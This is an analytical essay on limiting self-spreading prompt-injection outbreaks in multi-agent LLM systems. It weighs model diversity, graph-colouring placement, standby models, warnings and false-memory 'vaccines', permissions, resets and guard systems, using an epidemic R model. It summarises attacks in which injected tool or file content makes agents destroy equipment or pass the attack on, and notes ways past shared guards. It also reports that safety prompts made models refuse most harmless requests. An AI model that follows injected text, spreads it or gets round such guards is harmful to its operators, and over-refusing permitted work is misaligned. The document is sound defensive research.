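When somebody finds a new attack, an operator running several models may have to wait for several repairs instead of one. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to find weaknesses in its own models and fix them before release. Provider repairs can be very effective. OpenAI reports that attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. But those safeguards don't protect an agent running on Gemini or Kimi, even if the same attack works there.

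Waiting for several repairs is not always worse, though. Suppose a fixed attack text works equally well on three models, and a uniform population on any of them would have an R of 3. The three providers repair their models after 5, 10 and 15 days. An even mixture has an R of 3 for the first five days, 2 for the next five and 1 for the last five. A uniform population has an R of 3 until its provider repairs the model and 0 afterwards, so it is exposed for 5 days if the operator picked the quickest provider and 15 days if it picked the slowest. Nobody knows in advance which provider will be quickest for a given attack.

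With the mixture, the operator can also move every agent to the repaired model on day 5, provided that model's tests and prompts are ready for all of the work and its provider can handle the traffic. If one of the repairs is faulty, as CrowdStrike's update was, it breaks a third of the agents instead of all of them.

Some protection comes from software around the model, which providers often tie to their own products. Anthropic's detectors, for example, inspect what an agent's tools return and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In the test with the automated attacker, they cut the success rate of attempts against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, and the number of scenarios in which any attempt worked from 31 to 18. A firm with models from four companies can use four protection products, each with its own gaps and false alarms, or find one that works with every model. Either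 way, it has to check that an attack can't get past the protection on one model and then spread to the others.

### When a mixture does better work

A team of different models sometimes does better than the same team running on one model, which may be reason enough for a firm to use a mixture. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) arranged models in layers. Six open models each answered a question, the next layer used all six answers to write better ones, and a final model combined the results. With three layers, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model judges how often a system's answers beat reference answers. That was higher than GPT-4o's score and the 51.3% that WizardLM, one of the six, scored alone. These scores are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. Without the correction, WizardLM alone scored slightly higher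 than the full system, at 62.3% against 59.8%.

It wasn't clear that the gain came from using different models. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) kept the layered design but took several answers from the single best model instead of one from each of six. This version, called Self-MoA, beat the mixture by 6.6 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by an average of 3.8% on tests of general knowledge, code and mathematics. Repeated answers from one model already vary. Adding weaker models increased the variety, but the harm from their worse answers outweighed the benefit. The paper found that mixing models could still help, mainly when they were about equally good and had different strengths.

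*X-MAS* (2025) got a more favourable result by giving models different jobs. It tested 27 models on five functions, such as planning, checking and combining answers, in five fields that included mathematics and medicine. It then filled each role in four existing designs for teams of agents with a model that had done well at that role, without changing the designs. Teams of chatbots, which answer without reasoning at length first, improved by up to 8.4% on a set of mathematics problems. Teams that combined chatbots with reasoning models improved by up to 47% on problems from an American mathematics competition.

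Much of the 47% gain probably came from adding a stronger model to a team of weaker ones, since reasoning models are much better than other models at competition mathematics. The gain is therefore not good evidence that diversity itself improves the work. A fairer comparison for an operator would be with a team that runs the best reasoning model in every role. That team might cost more to run, but it would have no weaker agents for an attacker to target.

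The two papers' results are compatible because they used variety differently. In the layered systems every model did the same job, so a weaker model added mostly worse answers. In *X-MAS* each model did the job it was best at. Later work on voting is consistent with the layered-system result. In the 2026 test on Colombian law, 15 models voting together did worse than the best of them alone. Assigning models by role takes more testing to set up, since 27 models, five functions and five fields make 675 combinations, and the best choice for a role may change with the next release.

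Better work can therefore offset the added security risk when different models are best at different roles and none is much easier to attack than the others. Suppose a firm gives its agents 100,000 jobs a year. A mixed team completes one percentage point more of them, or 1,000 extra jobs, but raises the yearly chance of a serious break-in from 1% to 10%. The firm comes out ahead if a break-in does less harm than about 11,000 failed jobs. That might well be true for a firm whose agents draft advertisements, but a break-in at a bank whose agents can move money would probably do far more harm. If the second model were as hard to attack as the first, the yearly chance would rise much less and the bank might gain too. The best models from Google and Anthropic were nearly equal in this respect in December. The extra jobs also have to cover the cost of testing and integration, so a small firm needs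 a gain of more than one percentage point because it spreads that cost over fewer jobs.

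## Where should different models be placed, and what are the alternatives?

A second model protects a population much better in some positions than in others. The running example has six exposures per infected agent (d), a susceptibility of 0.5 (q) and a transfer ratio of 0.1 (c). If two equally common models are mixed at random, R is 1.65, so an outbreak can still grow. If the operator arranges them so that every contact is between agents running different models, R is 0.3. If each model has its own team and agents contact only their teammates, R is 3, the same as with one model.

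The only difference between these cases is s, the share of an agent's contacts that run the same model as it does. With s included, the formula is

R = d · q · (s + (1 − s) · c).

Ten models mixed at random give an R of 0.57, so in this example two well-placed models do better than ten scattered ones.

### Giving neighbours different models

Mathematicians call this problem graph colouring. Each agent is a dot, each connection is a line, and each model is a colour. The aim is to colour the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. O'Donnell and Sethu (2004), in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, applied the idea to computers that could each run one of several equivalent programs. They simulated several methods of assigning the programs on a network built from their university's e-mail logs. Combinations of methods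 withstood attack better than any single method.

O'Donnell and Sethu, in *Software Diversity as a Defense against Viral Propagation*, measured the epidemic threshold, which is how contagious a virus must be to keep spreading. Placing different software at random raised the threshold, and planned placement raised it further. In his doctoral thesis, *Security through network-wide diversity assignment*, O'Donnell points out that planning is useful because there are few programs to choose from. He also expects attackers to target the scheme that assigns the software, and suggests using several at once.

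Placement doesn't need a central planner, because each computer can choose its software knowing only what its neighbours run. In *Node Diversification in Complex Networks by Decentralized Coloring*, Garcia-Lebron, Myers and colleagues (2018) give each computer a random colour, which stands for its software, then pick one computer at a time and switch it to whichever colour is rarest among its neighbours. On a random network of 1,000 computers with about 15 connections each, this method with ten colours left almost no connections between computers of the same colour. Placing the ten colours at random would leave each computer with about 1.5 such connections, a tenth of its total, which is enough for an attack to keep spreading.

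The method also broke up a real e-mail network of 1,133 people with a few colours. But Garcia-Lebron and colleagues assume that nothing crosses between colours, so their results are a best case.

In some agent systems, two models are enough to ensure that agents that talk to each other run on different models. In a line of five agents like Lee and Tiwari's, the operator can put the first, third and fifth agents on one model and the other two on another. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, describe systems in which a main agent creates subagents, which may create their own, and each subagent has exactly one parent. Two models are enough there too if the operator alternates them from one level to the next and subagents do not also talk to each other.

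### Where colouring fails

Two models are enough to keep connected agents on different models only if the network has no loop with an odd number of agents. The smallest such loop is three agents who all talk to each other, two of whom must share a model if there are only two. A team in which everyone talks to everyone needs as many models as it has agents. If a team of six like this is split evenly between two models, 6 of its 15 connections join agents on the same model, so s is 0.4 and R is about 1.4. As the team grows, s approaches one half and R approaches 1.65, the figure for random placement.

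A shared folder or message board has the same effect because it connects everyone who reads it. No arrangement of two models could have separated the 1,200 or so agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident. Garcia-Lebron and colleagues also found that networks made of tight groups were harder to colour, and teams of agents often form such groups.

Contacts also change while agents work. *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a survey of software diversity, notes that researchers have studied colouring mostly in fixed networks and that repeating it whenever a network changes may take a lot of resources. In some settings nobody controls the contacts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated personal assistants whose owners exchange reports and other files. Each assistant received an average of 1.2 to 4.6 files from others, depending on how busy the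 setting was. Because the assistants have different owners, no single person could choose the models for all of them.

#### Attacks that keep their wording

The R of 0.3 also assumes that an attack works best on the model that sent it. Placement helps less if the attacker has tuned a text to model A and agents copy it exactly. An infected agent on A then exposes six agents on B and infects an average of 0.3, while an infected agent on B exposes six agents on A and infects an average of three. New infections are multiplied by 0.9 every two steps, so R is about 0.95. An outbreak that starts on A would reach 13 agents on average, compared with 1.4 if R were 0.3. Even perfect placement leaves R at 1.2 or higher for plain-language attacks with a c of 0.4 or more.

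#### Attacks and outages call for opposite layouts

*Would Diversity Really Increase the Robustness of the Routing Infrastructure*, by Caballero, recommends the opposite placement for internet routers that fail because of software defects. It divides the network into continuous regions that each use one product. The recommendations differ because a defect can stop a product's routers without spreading from one to another. If products alternate along every path, the failure of either one cuts every path.

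An operator of agents faces the same conflict. If two teams each run on a different provider's model, an outage at one provider stops only half of the work. If both teams alternate between the two models, an outage at either provider stops all of it, but an attack is less likely to get through.

A compromise is to keep small teams on one model each and connect them only to teams on other models. Suppose each of five agents has one contact outside the team, and an attack takes over all five. They would infect 2.5 outside agents on average if those ran the same model, but 0.25 if they ran a different one. An operator could get much of the benefit by assigning models to teams instead of individual agents, if there are few connections between teams.

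### A second model in one or two roles

An operator may want a second model only for the agents that read e-mail, web pages and other outside content. *Mind Viruses* points out that outsiders can usually reach only a few agents in an organisation, so an attacker needs text that spreads between agents to reach the rest. Suppose an agent that reads outside content writes to six others. If it runs a different model from those six, an attack that infects it also infects at least one of them about 26% of the time, compared with 98% if all seven ran the same model.

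Using a different model for the reader protects only the first step. The agents inside still share a model, so if one of them is infected, the outbreak grows as fast as it would in a uniform population. If attackers capture the reader ten times, the chance that at least one attack gets inside is about 95%. An attacker may also write a message that targets the inner model and rely on the reader to quote it without being affected. The operator can reduce this risk by letting the reader send only fixed fields, such as a date and an amount, but that rules out work that depends on the full text.

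The reader is also the best place for a highly resistant model that is too expensive to use everywhere. Which model fills this role matters more than whether it differs from the others, because a reader chosen only for being different could be several times easier to capture.

A different model can also review consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and software releases, before they happen. Goel and colleagues found that models judge similar models too favourably, which is a reason to choose a reviewer that differs from the agents it checks. The review works best if the reviewer sees only the proposed action and the owner's original order, because the conversation in between may contain the attack. Reviewing actions reduces the harm that an infected agent can do, but it does not lower R unless the reviewer also checks messages to other agents.

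The reviewer takes less testing than a full mixture because it answers only yes or no. The operator has to test how agents on the main model affect each other and how they affect the reviewer, which is two combinations instead of the four in a full mixture of two models. The reviewer delays each action and refuses some legitimate ones. The strongest models make many of the same errors, so a reviewer from another company will still miss some of what the first model missed. Fixed rules such as a spending limit avoid this problem.

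### Keeping a tested model in reserve

A standby is a second model that the operator has tested for the whole job but does not normally use. During an outbreak, every agent switches to it. The population stays uniform from day to day, so its auditors need to learn only one model. The seed industry made this kind of switch after the corn blight, and it took one production cycle.

Software agents need a much faster switch. With an R of 3, one infected agent becomes 121 after four generations and 3,280 after seven, so an operator who responds one generation later loses about three times as many agents. Changing models will rarely be quick enough to contain an outbreak this fast, so the first step has to be stopping the messages. The standby model then determines how soon work can resume.

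The alternative to switching to a standby model is to wait for the provider to repair the current one, which fixes the whole population at once and leaves prompts and tests mostly unchanged. If the repair takes five days and the switch takes one, the standby saves four days of stopped work. If the provider can block the attack within hours, the standby saves no time. The operator cannot know in advance how long the repair will take, and a standby that nobody has tested since the prompts last changed may take longer to bring into use than the repair.

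Switching models does not remove the infection, because the new model will read the same infected memories and files. The operator has to clean or restore the memories and files first. When rolling back a picture album is not enough, Ma and colleagues repeatedly split it into parts until they find the harmful picture. Their method looks for agents that keep retrieving the same picture, so finding text hidden in ordinary files would require a different search.

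If the standby is also susceptible, the outbreak can restart from any file the cleaning missed. If R was 3 on the first model, it falls to 0.3 on a standby that is a tenth as susceptible, but only to between 1.3 and 2.7 at the ratios Wu and colleagues measured with unsafe records. A standby that is more susceptible than the first model would make the outbreak worse.

The operator can test the standby model against the attack before switching, because by then it has a copy of the attack. With d at 6, R is below 1 if the standby adopts the attack less than one time in six. If seventeen attempts all fail, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below this. If the standby fails the test, the operator has to keep the messages off until the repair is ready, so it also needs a plan for working without messages.

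### Defences that keep one model

The other ways to lower R are to make agents harder to infect, reduce their contacts, or shorten the time they stay infected, and none of these requires a second model.

#### Warnings and false memories

A short warning almost eliminated the spread of harmful actions in *Mind Viruses*, but warnings can also make agents less cooperative. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this tradeoff in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. One agent received instructions to destroy the equipment, and the researchers recorded how often the team avoided carrying them out. They tested general safety instructions and "vaccines", which are invented memories of safely handling a suspicious message. The passive versions taught agents to refuse, and the active ones also taught them to alert their colleagues. A separate test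 counted how often agents followed harmless but unusual requests. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models.

| Defence | Attacks that failed | Unusual harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Instructions and active vaccines worked about equally well against attacks, but only the instructions made agents much less cooperative. With either passive or active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o stopped every attack. But the share of harmless requests it followed fell from 92% to 26% with passive instructions and 17% with active ones. An operator who tested only for security would have missed this drop. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of cooperation is narrow, because following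 odd requests is only part of working together. A narrower warning, like the one in *Mind Viruses* about requests to do something and pass it on, may reduce cooperation less because few ordinary requests look like that.

Resistance also varied by model. Without a defence, GPT-4o mini resisted 50% of attacks, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo each resisted 86%, a gap larger than the average gain from any of the defences. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse with instructions, resisting 67 to 72% of attacks, though with 36 runs per condition some of the drop may be chance. An operator with a mixed population would have to find a suitable warning for each model. All five models are old, so the pattern is more useful than the exact percentages.

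#### Varied instructions

Giving each agent different instructions is the nearest equivalent to memory randomisation, which makes copies of one program differ. This could work, because *Mind Viruses* found that an agent's existing instructions affect its susceptibility and that self-spreading texts break easily when the set-up changes. But *Share-Borne AI Virus* tuned one set of attack instructions on practice scenarios, then used it unchanged with new goals, user profiles and tasks. In the larger simulations, the attack still reached 60 to 80% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight handovers. An attacker who practises on varied set-ups can apparently find a text that works in most of them.

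The team had to tune the attack separately for each model, and some models took much more effort than others. Adding a second model may therefore create more work for an attacker than adding a second set of instructions.

#### Fewer contacts and permissions

R falls in proportion to d, the average number of agents exposed. With q at 0.5, reducing d from six to below two brings R below 1, whatever c is. The main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* depended on assistants sending their drafts to an outside service run by the attacker, which restored the attack text each time. Strict limits on outgoing traffic block that method, so each assistant's own summarising and rewriting degrades the attack text at every step. By default, OpenClaw, the agent software in the experiments, lets assistants fetch pages from any public site.

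*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calculates the combined effect of isolating messages, quarantining imported files, protecting stored state from changes and removing infected agents faster. In its example, R falls from 1.09 to 0.38, but the numbers are invented and illustrate only how the effects combine.

Permissions limit what an infected agent can do and sometimes which other agents it can reach. Cai and colleagues found four flaws in how OpenClaw manages subagents. A new subagent could inherit all of its parent's memory, including any malicious instructions in it. Subagents could also use resources their jobs did not need, keep working from out-of-date memory, and shut down agents they had no authority over. Cai and colleagues confirmed the flaws with models from five more companies, so changing models would not have fixed any of them. They propose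 giving each subagent only the memory and resources its role needs, and checking each request against a central list of permissions.

#### Resets

Regular resets reduce d by shortening the time an agent stays infected. In the running example, an infected agent hands on material twice an hour for three hours. If the operator resets every agent hourly, an infection that starts at a random moment lasts half an hour on average, so the agent exposes one other and R is 0.5. This works only if the reset also restores the agent's memory and files to a clean state, since files carried the texts through the virus chain in *Mind Viruses*. Restoring everything hourly would also erase whatever the agents had learned, which may be why they have memory.

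#### Filtering messages and repairing agents

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, criticize most guards for looking only for the agents that an attacker controls directly. In one of their experiments, defending against those agents but ignoring the ones they had already persuaded left the attack's success rate 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for malicious tools. INFA-GUARD uses the agents' messages and who talks to whom to classify each agent as an attacker, infected or harmless. It assumes that an infected agent should have an attacker or another infected agent among its neighbours, which helps it catch mistakes. It then replaces attackers and has a language model remove harmful content from infected agents' replies.

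The INFA-GUARD defence was tested against five kinds of attack on teams of agents running GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. After three rounds of messages, attacks succeeded 43% of the time on average without a defence and 10% with INFA-GUARD. For malicious tools on GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 67.5% to 2.1%. Another guard, AgentSafe, instead raised the success rate of misleading maths answers on the same model from 18.0% to 31.3%. Three of the five attacks tried to persuade agents of wrong answers to test questions, which is different from content written to copy itself.

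INFA-GUARD replaces an attacker with a copy of a harmless agent, including its base model, role, memory and tools. In a mixed population, this could gradually replace one model with another. Ma and colleagues object that contagious cures make agents more alike, and this seems to apply here too. A guard that screens every agent is also a shared component, so a message that evades it can get through to every agent.

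Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAIGuard* that such repairs come too late, because an agent cannot take back a leaked secret, and that isolating suspects disrupts the team. Their system estimates how each message would affect the whole group before delivering it, and if the effect looks harmful, it blocks the message or asks the sender to rewrite it. In a trial with six agents, an attack through one agent's tool changed no agent's state by more than 3%, but changed the state of the whole system by 52%. These percentages measure changes in numerical summaries of the states, not the share of work that went wrong, but they suggest that checking agents one at a time can miss an attack. Shi and colleagues report that SAIGuard reduces successful attacks without making the team less useful.

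### The options compared

The R values in the table come from the running example.

| Option | What it changes | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models at random | Share of contacts exposed to the full q; R falls from 3 to 1.65 | Simulations of computer networks | A second model for all kinds of work |
| Two models, neighbours differ | The same share, down to zero; R falls to between 0.3 and 0.95 | O'Donnell and Sethu; Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, on computers | Stable contacts; either provider's outage can stop all work |
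| Different model for readers | Applies c at the first step only | Calculation | Tests for one more role |
| Different model as reviewer | Harm per infected agent, not R | Goel and colleagues, on biased judging | Delays and wrong refusals |
| Standby model | q after the switch, and time out of action | The 1970 change of corn seed | Keeping unused prompts and tests current |
| Warning in the prompt | q | *Mind Viruses*; Peigné and colleagues | Less cooperation, depending on the wording and model |
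| False memory | q | Peigné and colleagues | Little on average, but uneven protection |
| Varied instructions | q for some agents | Weak, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests attackers can adapt | More prompts to maintain |
| Fewer message channels | d | Lee and Tiwari; *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Less information for each agent |
| Fewer permissions | Harm, and sometimes d | Cai and colleagues, on the flaws | Defining each role's needs |
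| Resets to a clean state | Recovery time, and so d | Calculation | Lost memory and work |
| Filters and repair | q and recovery time | Zhou and colleagues; Shi and colleagues | False alarms and a shared point of failure |

Several of these effects multiply if they work independently. Suppose an operator halves d by closing some channels and halves q with a warning. R falls from 3 to 0.75 with a single model, or to 0.41 with a second model mixed in at random. If an attacker finds a text that gets past the warning, R rises to 1.5 in the single-model population but to about 0.8 in the mixed one, provided that the new text still spreads between models at a tenth of the rate between agents running the same model.
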